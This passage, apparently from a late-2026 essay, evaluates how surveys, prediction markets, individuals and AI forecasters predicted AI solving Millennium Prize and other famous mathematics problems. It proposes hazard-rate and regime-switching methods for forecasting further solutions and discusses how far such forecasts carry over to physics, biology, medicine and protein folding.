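Panelists with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad medals and to rising FrontierMath scores. A mathematician with a low forecast replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI systems solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. That low score was a poor basis for a forecast running to 2040, and within a year the best models had reached about 90 percent.

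Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities thought that language models could not do this kind of work. Some said it would require "entirely new architectures", and one argued that nobody knew how to train a model beyond the level of human experts. They were wrong about language models, since the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results came from language models with tools. Whether such problems need deep new concepts is still undecided.

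Some optimists were also partly wrong about why Navier–Stokes would suit AI. They thought it would because computers could explore it numerically, but OpenAI's agents extended a theoretical construction. Numerical work did matter for the November proof of the case without an outside force.

The forecasters who gave low estimates also relied on base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. We can use the two hazard rates estimated from Wikipedia's conjectures to check how much the panel's medians differ from the historical record. The table gives the chance of at least one solution among the six open problems from September 2025 to the end of each year.

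| Deadline | Experts' median | Historical rate of 0.0059 | Historical rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| 2030 | 20% | 17% | 27% |
| 2040 | 60% | 42% | 60% |

The median forecasts are close to what one would predict by ignoring AI. Few panelists can have calculated them this way, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, the median expert expected AI to contribute to solutions of Millennium problems about as often as people would have solved them on their own. That was a defensible starting point in 2025, but it barely allowed for the possibility that AI could work faster than mathematicians.

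### Dan Mayland's forecast

Mayland gave AI a 40 percent chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median. He told FRI in an interview that the biggest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and took the statement fairly seriously. He also thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040.

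He considered a base rate but gave it little weight. The problems were on average about 100 years old and mathematicians had solved one of the seven, which he described as not exactly rapid progress. One solution in 700 problem-years is a rate of about 0.0014 per problem per year, which is too low because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000. A problem solved in 1950 could not have been on the list, so the years before 2000 don't belong in the calculation.

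Mayland also did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He said he might have believed too much of the hype, or assumed that problems that are hard for people are also hard for machines. He thought the second mistake was more likely, and he was right. He was surprised that the other panelists had not raised their forecasts more in response to Hassabis, and suspected that the Clay rules were keeping their forecasts low.

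### Markets and pooled forecasts

Forecasts on Metaculus contradicted one another. The pooled forecast for *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* was 58 percent when predictions closed. In November 2025, 61 users gave September 2031 as the median date for the next solution and a 25 percent chance that it would come before October 2028, which implies a chance of less than 25 percent before 2028. The two groups answered at different times, but little had happened in mathematics to justify such a large drop, and the older forecast turned out to be better.

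Metaculus users were also unsure whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, giving it a 38 percent probability in November 2025 (isinlor, 2020). They expected Yang–Mills to remain unsolved until 2052, the Riemann hypothesis until 2059 and P versus NP until 2072. A year later, AI had settled the Riemann hypothesis and half of the Yang–Mills problem.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for an independent AI solution moved two years later, from December 2033 to December 2035. The chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39.3 to 26.5 percent. Some fall was reasonable, because 17 months without a solution would have lowered the chance to about 29 percent at a constant hazard rate. The forecast otherwise barely changed, and the small remaining drop was in the wrong direction, given that models had won Olympiad gold and disproved the unit distance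 conjecture since January 2025. Some predictions may not have been updated, as the question had only 14 forecasters at the start and 17 at the end.

Manifold's traders were no more consistent. In July 2025 they gave a 31 percent chance on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and a 55 percent chance for the same period on *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* If the rules were the same, a trader could have bet on a solution in the first market and against one in the second. The two bets would have cost 31 + 45 = 76 in play money and paid 100 whatever happened. With real money at stake, traders would probably have done this until the prices matched.

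In October 2025, traders in Manifold's market on 129 conjectures gave a 17 percent chance that AI would solve one of them before 2026 and an 18 percent chance before 2027. Those odds made a solution far more likely in the last weeks of 2025 than in all of 2026. That is implausible, and with 16 traders it probably reflects a few careless bets. In Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, 20 traders put 86 percent on no proof and 8 percent on a proof by people and AI together. The proof that came was such a collaboration, but it counts under the market's rules only if a prestigious journal publishes it before the deadline.

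People betting real money were also surprised. Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, had a market on which mathematical problems AI would solve. Williams reports that traders gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds and that the price jumped when Alpöge made his announcement. The proof was already four days old, so people who knew of it either did not trade or traded too little to move the price.

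Mowshowitz quotes a report that traders in a real-money market then raised the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to over 50 percent within about a week. To move from 5 to 50 percent, a trader must think the week's news was 19 times as likely if a solution was coming as if it wasn't. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP were strong evidence about AI, but they did not overcome the known barriers to a proof about P and NP. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the old price was too low. He also thinks the 16 percent chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 is too high, and the prices for 2029 and later are too low.

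### What individuals expected

Hassabis said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians would solve a problem, which reporters later identified as Navier–Stokes, in a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved it about two months after that period ended, so Hassabis was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about which company would solve it. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. AI first solved one of those problems 15 months later.

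Harmonic's founders, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, discussed dates in a podcast when they still hoped that AI would win the Olympiad in 2024. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* includes a rough transcript. They guess 2026 for Navier–Stokes, which they consider one of the easier problems, and perhaps 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. No survey or market came as close. But these were casual guesses by people with a company to promote, and anyone who searches enough old podcasts will find some guesses that were right by chance.

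Mathematicians outside the companies mostly expected the Riemann hypothesis to stay unsolved. Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. He was speculating and gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored, but it was 24 years too late. In March, he had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new kind of mathematics or a connection nobody has found. In 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the hypothesis. The same year, Andrew Sutherland, who in November 2026 was one of the first people to check the AI's proof, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

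Timothy Gowers changed his expectations in May 2026, sooner than most, but he didn't predict when any particular problem would be solved, so his view can't be scored either.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write mathematics papers by itself that matched the best papers of 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25 percent chance. Epoch AI's interview with him, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, introduces him as a careful observer who is sometimes sceptical and sometimes enthusiastic about AI. He conceded in 2026, with more than three years left. He could find out that he was wrong because he had made a public bet with a clear condition.

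### Why so many forecasts were late

Base rates explain much of the expert panel's caution in 2025, when AI had not yet solved any famous problem. They are a weaker justification for the forecasts of summer 2026. At historical rates, people had a 2 to 3 percent chance of solving one of six Millennium problems in half a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters that summer gave AI 5 percent for the year. Their forecast was about twice the human rate, and they made it after a spring in which AI had disproved a conjecture that leading geometers had worked on for decades.

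Strict resolution rules explain delays of only a few years. The Clay Institute's two-year wait means that only solutions published by the end of 2028 can count by the end of 2030. At the higher historical rate, this lowers the panel's calculated chance from 27 to 18 percent for 2030, and from 60 to 55 percent for 2040. The rules can't explain why Metaculus users expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2059, because peer review takes far less than 33 years. They also can't explain the 5 and 10 percent forecasts for 2026, which would have been close to zero under the Clay rules.

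Forecasters' lack of access to the companies' internal models explains errors of months. In the summer of 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have judged the strength of the model that would soon settle Navier–Stokes. Forecasters could have allowed for companies having better models than they had released, but they couldn't have known how much better. This hardly matters for a forecast that named 2035 or 2050, since released models would have caught up with any internal model of 2026 long before then.

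Doubt about company claims is harder to assess because it was often justified. A month after LEAP's second round closed, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced Erdős solutions that turned out to be old papers. Forecasters who ignored everything AI companies said about mathematics would have avoided that error, but they would also have ignored Hassabis's prediction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, forecasters should have expected it in six to 18. Hassabis predicted 18 months and it took 20, well within that allowance. The rule comes from a single period of fast progress,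 though, and leaders' promises would be much less accurate if progress stalled.

Some predicted dates were too late because people did not revise them. On Metaculus, the expected date for the Riemann hypothesis moved from 2059 in November 2025 to the 2040s by July 2026 and to 2035 by mid-November 2026. The first figure comes from a different question, but the direction is clear. Mowshowitz points out that many users leave old predictions in place, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Even so, a forecast that keeps moving in the same direction is a sign that forecasters are reacting too little to each piece of news, because if they expect next month's date to be earlier, they should already have moved it.

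### Would AI forecasters have done better?

AI systems are now about as good as professional forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every program individually.

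FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from FRI's own benchmark. De Neufville (2026) does too in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though he had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small. De Neufville and Good Judgment both have a commercial interest in the answer, but the Metaculus results make parity on short-term questions hard to dismiss.

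There is no evidence that AI forecasters would have predicted AI's progress in mathematics better than human forecasters did, and the little evidence available suggests that they were just as wrong. Alexander attributes the 5 percent forecast of summer 2026 to both the top AI forecasters and the top human ones, and says that both have underestimated AI progress every year.

Claude did worse on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a solution within 40 days and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Historical rates for human mathematicians imply a chance of 0.06 to 0.11 percent for a single problem over 40 days, so Claude's forecast was slightly too low even for a world without AI. Reviewing the mistake, Claude acknowledged that it should have taken the question itself as a hint that someone might already have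 a proof.

One exchange with a chatbot is not a fair test of specialised forecasting programs, but those programs face the same difficulties as people because they can't see unreleased models and have few past solutions to learn from. Good Judgment also argues that an AI forecaster that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. On these questions, it would have copied the market's low odds before the Riemann proof and its overreaction on P versus NP afterwards.

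## How can the next solutions be forecast?

Many of the forecasts that predicted solutions too late relied on how fast people used to solve problems. A forecaster in December 2026 can do better by measuring how fast people and AI systems solve them now. This requires a list of problems chosen before the solutions arrived, so that it also includes problems that remain unsolved.

### The current rate on a fixed list

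Manifold's market on 129 famous conjectures uses such a list, frozen on 1 August 2025. At least five of the conjectures now have an answer:

- Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July 2026.
- ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents and people work on open problems together, has a Lean-checked proof of Sendov's conjecture dated 5 August. The conjecture limits how far a polynomial's zeros can lie from the points where its derivative is zero.
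- OpenAI's release of 6 October includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.
- The local smoothing proof of 26 October implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture.
- Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

A full check of the list might find more. As late as April 2026, traders gave AI only a 29 percent chance of solving any of the 129 problems by the earliest deadline they could bet on.

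| Period | Problem-years | Known solutions | Rate per problem per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 118 | 0 | 0 |
| July to 4 December 2026 | 54 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Whole period | 172 | 5 | 0.03 |

The rate over the whole period is three to five times the historical one, but this average is misleading because all five solutions came after 1 July, in the last 54 of the 172 problem-years. If the hazard rate had been constant, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 300. Splitting the period at 1 July exaggerates the contrast, because the date was chosen after seeing when the solutions arrived. Even so, 0.09 per problem per year is a better estimate of the current rate than 0.03. With five solutions, the 95 percent interval is 0.03 to 0.21, and the real uncertainty is larger because two of the five came from OpenAI's models in the same month.

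Over the same 16 months, AI settled two of the six open Millennium problems, a rate of 0.26 per open problem per year. Two solutions are too few to prove that the most famous problems are now solved faster than others, but companies do have more reason to spend money on the famous ones.

Before November, one could suspect that the companies were solving only the famous problems that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis ended that suspicion, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. But it does so for only one problem, and some of the more than 120 unsolved conjectures on the Manifold list may suit AI badly.

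### Longer lists and their faults

A list of 129 problems yields few solutions to count. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is longer and ranks its entries by importance. Language models compare problems two at a time, and a statistical model combines the results. ProofAtlas gives full weight to OpenAI's models and Claude, 0.95 to GLM and 0.90 to DeepSeek, and describes these weights as modelling choices. The edition of 6 October 2026 drew its 500 problems from a pool of 1,273. It labels 238 as open and 243 as open with some cases solved. Another 11 are open despite a disputed claim, six have a claimed solution under review, and two have only a conditional rank.

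ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of what will be solved next. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues counted apparent proofs of 90 of the top 500 problems, but ProofAtlas lists only six as under review. They may have used a different edition of the list, or its status labels may lag, since only 148 of the 500 entries have a separately dated status note. Anyone who wants to use the list to estimate the rate at which problems are solved should save one edition and check each problem in it. New editions can replace solved problems with open ones, so the current list will always look mostly unsolved.

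It would also be a mistake to turn the 90 proofs into an annual rate, because the problems a new model solves on its first pass over a list are the ones it can solve cheaply. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and published its results on 6 October. Solving 18% of the list in those 39 days is a hazard rate of nearly 2 a year, which would leave only about 40 of the 500 problems open by the end of 2027. But when Adamczewski and Bloom went back over their 68 conjectures with the same model, each new solution cost several times as much as on the first pass.

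The choice of problems changes the count as well. On 2 December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) said that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. But OpenAI's October release alone contains about 234 full solutions. The difference presumably lies in how important a problem must be to count. Forecasters can get around this by giving each problem a weight, for example 100 points for the Riemann hypothesis and 10 for a typical Erdős problem. They have to set the weights beforehand, because press coverage makes any newly solved problem look more important.

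Even a fixed list of problems can be revised. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems from its FrontierMath: Open Problems list in July 2026 because the programs that check answers to them might miss correct solutions. On 16 September, Epoch AI also changed how it credits solutions that people and AI find together, according to its *Open Problems*. A jump in the score that month could therefore be partly due to the rule change.

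### A hazard rate that rises

The simplest way to let the hazard rate grow is to assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If it starts at h₀ and doubles every d years, the chance that a problem is still open after t years is

S(t) = exp(−(h₀d / ln 2) · (2^(t/d) − 1))

The table starts from the current rate of 0.09. The doubling times are assumptions.

| Hazard rate | Solved within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
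|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.09 | 9% | 16% | 24% |
| Doubles every two years | 10% | 23% | 38% |
| Doubles every year | 12% | 32% | 60% |
| Doubles every six months | 18% | 62% | 98% |

A one-year forecast depends more on the starting rate than on the doubling time, and the starting rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A three-year forecast depends almost entirely on the doubling time, and nobody has good data on it. The Manifold list shows that the rate rose in the summer of 2026, but a single jump is equally consistent with steady doubling and with a one-time step to a new plateau.

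Estimating a doubling time would require solution dates for a fixed list of problems over at least three or four periods, with several solutions in each. It would also help to know which problems the companies attempted, since the rate of solutions can rise simply because they try more problems.

Calendar time is only a stand-in for the models' ability, though. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts, while four other models all failed. For a problem like that, the chance of a solution is close to zero until a strong enough model exists and close to one once somebody gives that model the problem. The hazard rate therefore rises in steps as companies finish new models, and a smooth curve is accurate only as an average over many problems.

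The natural data for a model of this kind are the scores of successive systems on the same open problems with the same budget. FrontierMath Erdős was designed to provide them, but its only scores so far are four zeros and one 2, out of 68, so a curve fitted to them would mean little. Scores on the OEIS conjectures are more informative, but those problems are so much easier that a curve fitted to them may not apply to the Hodge conjecture.

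### One new ability can solve several problems

Problems also depend on each other, sometimes logically. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom included one conjecture for each value, so proving any one would settle all three.

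Problems can also be linked more loosely, by a shared method. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), describes a favourite trick that replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He found the trick, and two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart".

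In the same October release, one paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite it. OpenAI's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new papers. Such links also spread errors, since a mistake in either paper would invalidate the answer.

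Partial results can be early signs of a full solution. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the quasi-Riemann result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (quoted by Leech and colleagues). If specialists believed that, the result should have greatly raised their probability of a full proof. Aaronson took it that way, and mentioned the result when he warned his dinner companion against expecting several more years. The full proof came out 45 days after the October release, and Häggström reports it was still a huge surprise.

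A simple way to build such links into a forecast is to assume two possible regimes, as in this example with invented inputs. In the slow regime, each problem has a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, roughly what people managed without AI. In the fast regime, the rate is 0.5. A forecaster starts with a 10 percent probability for the fast regime and watches six problems. Within a year, one of them is solved.

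| | Fast regime | Slow regime |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a first solution within a year | 95% | 5.8% |
| The two multiplied | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Probability after the solution | 64% | 36% |
| Chance of another within three months, among the five left | 46% | 1.2% |

Dividing each product by the sum of both gives the probabilities after the solution, so the fast regime has a probability of 9.5 / (9.5 + 5.2), or 64 percent. The chance of another solution within three months is 0.64 × 46 + 0.36 × 1.2, or about 30 percent. Someone certain of the slow regime would say 1 percent. The problems in this example have no mathematical connection and are linked only because the same unknown regime applies to all of them.

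If another solution arrives within those three months, the probability of the fast regime rises to about 98 percent. The solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis came 73 days apart, so a forecaster using these inputs would have been almost sure of the fast regime by 20 November.

The result is sensitive to the prior and to the date of the first solution. With a prior of 1 percent instead of 10, the first solution raises the probability of the fast regime only to 14 percent. The calculation used only the fact that the solution came within a year. With the 10 percent prior, a solution after five weeks would raise the probability to 81 percent, but one on the last day of the year would raise it only to 23 percent, because in a fast regime all six problems would rarely have remained unsolved that long.

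The model's biggest weakness is that both of its regimes treat all six problems alike. AI might be fast on equations and primes but slow on the topology of algebraic equations. A more careful forecaster would add a regime in which some of the remaining problems stay hard and give it a substantial probability.

### Extrapolating from costs

Another approach is to measure how the share of problems solved rises with spending. On the OEIS conjectures, each tenfold increase in the budget raised that share by about ten percentage points. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 percent with a limit of $200 per conjecture. On that trend, reaching 74 percent would take a limit of $200,000 per conjecture.

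The forecast depends on prices. If the cost of a given level of ability fell tenfold each year, which is only an assumption, $200 would buy in three years what $200,000 buys today. If budgets also grew tenfold in that time, the share solved would reach 84 percent. The straight line must eventually flatten, since no system can solve more than 100 percent of the problems, and a few of the formal statements are faulty.

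The effect of money is also hard to separate from that of better models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30 percent of the conjectures with a limit of $50, and Fable 5 solved 14 points more with a limit of $200. The higher limit should have added about six points, so the better model would account for about eight, as much as a sixfold increase in the budget would add. But Fable 5 worked on a random subset of only 100 conjectures, and chance alone could explain a difference of eight points.

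Extrapolating from single attempts can give badly wrong forecasts for harder problems. If every attempt at an Erdős conjecture had an independent 3 percent chance of success, 100 attempts at $300 each would solve any given conjecture with 95 percent probability, for $30,000. The real probability would be far lower, because Astra's successes were concentrated on a few conjectures.

For famous problems, the main question is whether anyone has seriously tried to solve them with AI. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a single agent with a single prompt. Navier–Stokes took about 10,000 agents. Most of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model have therefore probably never received a large AI effort.

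A failed low-effort attempt should barely change a forecast. Suppose current systems have a 20 percent chance of being able to solve a problem with a large effort, and that if they can, a low-effort attempt would succeed one time in 20. After one low-effort attempt fails, the 20 percent drops to about 19 percent. The failed attempts that Noam Brown of OpenAI mentioned in August, which apparently included Millennium problems according to The Algorithmic Bridge, were therefore weak evidence about Navier–Stokes.

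### Running out of easy problems

In mathematics, unlike in most fields, a proved theorem stays proved, as djbinder points out, so each solution permanently reduces the supply of open problems. When AI speeds up solving and people keep posing problems at the old pace, the rate of solutions first jumps and then falls.

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 open problems, mathematicians pose ten new ones a year and the hazard rate is 0.01, so the total stays level. Then AI raises the hazard rate to 0.2.

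| Years after the change | Open problems | Solutions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 400 | 80 |
| 10 | 179 | 36 |
| Long run | 50 | 10 |

Within five years, announcements fall by more than half, although AI is as capable as ever. The rate per open problem stays at 0.2 throughout, so it is a better measure to track than the number of headlines, which would make progress appear to have stalled.

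In practice that rate would probably fall too, because AI solves the easier problems first. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom set up his website partly in the hope that modern techniques would clear away the obscure Erdős problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". The rate for that core could be far lower than for the whole list.

Bloom's site also shows how hard it is to see depletion. It listed 685 problems as open in October 2025 and 652 in August 2026. AI solved many problems in that period, but the total fell only slightly, partly because Bloom kept adding more. The list was also changing quickly before AI began to find proofs. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", or 67 a year, though some of them had been solved years earlier. A forecaster should subtract that background rate before crediting AI with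 later changes.

How fast new problems appear may matter as much as how fast old ones are solved. Brown said in August that OpenAI's model was not posing interesting new conjectures. If that remains true, the supply of new problems depends on people, who now have to understand hundreds of AI proofs before they can ask good questions about them. If AI learns to pose problems that mathematicians care about, new problems could appear faster than anyone can solve them.

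AI has already solved some of the most famous problems, and it has not solved problems in order of expected difficulty. Few people would have expected it to solve the Riemann hypothesis before hundreds of lesser conjectures that are still open.

### Published forecasts for the remaining problems

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus users | Someone solves the Yang–Mills problem | Median 2052 |
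| November 2025 | Metaculus users | Someone settles P versus NP | Median 2072 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus users | An independent AI solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |
| Late November 2026 | Traders in a real-money market | A verified answer to P versus NP by the end of 2026 | 16% |
| Late November 2026 | Traders in a real-money market | Someone settles P versus NP before 2028 | Over 50% |

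Only the market prices are more recent than the Riemann proof. They imply a 16 percent chance in the last five weeks of 2026, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.7 a year, but the price for 2028 implies a rate of only about 0.5 during 2027. The higher rate in 2026 makes sense if traders suspect that a company already has a proof and will soon release it. That suspicion isn't absurd after the events of the autumn, but if no proof appears by January, the price for 2028 should fall to about 40 percent.

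Rumours are the other source of current information. In September, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* included the Hodge conjecture among its tags. The next month OpenAI published its construction of Yang–Mills theory, which may be what the article was about. The Hodge conjecture was still open on 4 December. Such reports deserve some weight, because the rumours before the Navier–Stokes result had some basis, but they are unreliable about which problem will be solved and when.

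The chance that at least one of the four remaining Millennium problems will be solved by the end of 2027 is 4 percent at the historical rate of 0.01, 32 percent at the rate from the Manifold list, and 67 percent at the recent Millennium rate of 0.26. The market's price for P versus NP alone is between 32 and 67 percent, which is hard to defend because the barriers to solving that problem are the best understood.

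### A forecast for one named problem

The following steps use the Hodge conjecture, with a deadline at the end of 2028. The same steps work for any famous problem.

1. Write down what counts. Here it is a complete proof or disproof, made public by the deadline, that independent specialists have confirmed as an answer to the official problem. A journal or a Clay prize would need a later deadline.
2. Subtract the time for checking. Mathlib lacks several of the definitions that the conjecture needs, so three months is a reasonable allowance. That leaves about 1.8 years for someone to find the answer.
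3. Calculate the chance at the historical rates. This gives 1 to 2 percent, which is a floor unless mathematicians have stopped trying.
4. Calculate it again at the current rate from a frozen list. A rate of 0.09 gives 15 percent. The interval from 0.03 to 0.21 gives anything from 5 to 31 percent.
5. Allow for change in the rate. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rate drops to 0.02 because the easier problems are gone, a 40 percent chance that it stays at 0.09, and a 40 percent chance that it doubles every year. The three cases give 4, 15 and 28 percent, and the weighted average is 18 percent. The weights are a matter of judgement, and it is worth trying others.
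6. Adjust for the problem itself, but not by much. OpenAI's partial results and the possibility of a counterexample count in favour of an early answer. The difficulty of checking one counts against it. Specialists misjudged too many problems in 2026 for their intuition to justify more than doubling or halving the odds, which here means a range from about 10 to 31 percent.
7. Decide in advance which news would change the forecast. A solution to another Millennium problem should raise it, and more so if the problem is in a nearby field. An expensive attempt that fails should lower it. If the forecast moves in the same direction several months in a row, the next revision should be larger.

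## Do these forecasts carry over to physics, biology and medicine?

The forecast for the Hodge conjecture allowed three months for checking the answer, but in medicine checking can take ten years. A claim about nature needs measurements, which may require patients, animals or a machine that nobody has built yet. Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle in 1964, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did not find it until 2012. Better reasoning might have improved the design of their collider, but its 27-kilometre tunnel would still have had to be dug.

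### Idea, test and acceptance

The time to a solution has three parts. Someone has to find the right idea, test it, and persuade other specialists or a regulator to accept it. Suppose AI makes one part k times faster, and that part used to take a share p of the total. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − p + p/k

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies it to a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses together take 5 percent of the time. Doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5 percent.

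| | Idea | Test and acceptance | Total | Total if ideas come 100 times faster | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjecture | 100 years | 2 years | 102 years | 3 years | 97% |
| New drug | 4.5 years | 10 years | 14.5 years | 10 years | 31% |
| Blekhman's example, for a five-year project | 3 months | 4.75 years | 5 years | 4.75 years | 5% |

The conjecture row combines the average wait at a hazard rate of 0.01 with the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year rule. The drug row uses round figures and counts from when a company begins looking for a compound.

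The comparison is a little unfair to medicine. The 100 years measure how long a conjecture stays open, while the other two rows describe single successful projects. A disease can also go without a treatment for a century because nobody has had the right idea, and then AI could save far more than 31 percent.

A second, more realistic calculation accounts for the failure of most ideas in the empirical sciences. Suppose a laboratory needs half a year to find a candidate and a year to test it, and one candidate in ten works. On average it needs ten rounds, which take 15 years, and acceptance takes another two.

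| What AI changes | Average time to an accepted solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 years |
| Ideas come 100 times faster | 12 years |
| Two candidates in ten work instead of one | 9.5 years |
| Both | 7 years |
| Both, and tests take half as long | 4.5 years |

In this example with invented numbers, doubling the share of good ideas saves more time than producing ideas 100 times faster. Whether AI speeds up medicine may therefore depend on how well it chooses what to test.

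The example also assumes that one test settles whether a candidate works. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A drug may fail in a dish because the idea behind it is wrong or because the cells were unhealthy, and researchers often have to repeat the experiment to find out which.

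### Prizes and challenges outside mathematics

There seems to be no good dataset of how long scientific prize problems stayed open, nothing comparable to the two studies of Wikipedia's conjectures. The best alternative is to look at individual cases.

| Challenge | Opened | Met | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude prize: find a ship's east–west position at sea | 1714 | 1762, in a sea trial | 48 |
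| CASP: predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | 1994 | 2020 | 26 |
| Ansari X Prize: fly a privately built crewed spacecraft to 100 km twice in two weeks | 1996 | 2004 | 8 |
| Google Lunar X Prize: land a private rover on the Moon | 2007 | Lapsed in 2018 without a winner | Over 10 |
| Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance: a fast test to guide the use of antibiotics | 2014 | 2024 | 10 |

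Four solutions in a little over 100 problem-years is a rate of about 0.04 a year, four times the higher rate for conjectures. Using that figure would be unwise because it comes from only five cases, and people remember prizes that somebody won. Most sponsors, unlike the Clay Mathematics Institute, also set goals they expect someone to reach within a decade or so.

The first longitude prize shows how long acceptance can take. John Harrison, a clockmaker, finished his fourth sea clock in 1759, and it kept time well enough to pass its first trial, a voyage to Jamaica that ended in January 1762. The officials in charge suspected luck and demanded a second voyage, which took place in 1764. Parliament made the last payment in 1773, eleven years after the first trial. That delay alone could have made a forecast of when someone would "solve" longitude wrong by a decade.

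New instruments make base rates even less reliable in the empirical sciences. *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) explains that biology depends heavily on technology, and that whole fields appear or die within a few years. The gene-editing tool CRISPR and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, let biologists alter and observe things they previously could not. The hazard rate of a question in biology can therefore stay near zero for decades, then jump when someone invents the right tool.

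### Protein structure prediction

Predicting a protein's shape is the best-known scientific problem that AI has solved outside mathematics. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining that shape experimentally can take months or years. Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, calls protein folding a grand challenge that the company's AlphaFold system solved.

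CASP, a contest held every two years, made the progress measurable. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently determined but not published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predictions, and independent assessors score these from 0 to 100 against the measured shapes. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as an experimental result.

For about a decade, the best typical score in the hardest category stayed around 40. The first version of AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and the second raised it to 87 in 2020, with 92 across all categories. Extending a straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores would have predicted about 78 in 2020 and success in 2022, one contest later than it happened. Before 2018, the same method would have given no date for success because the scores were roughly flat.

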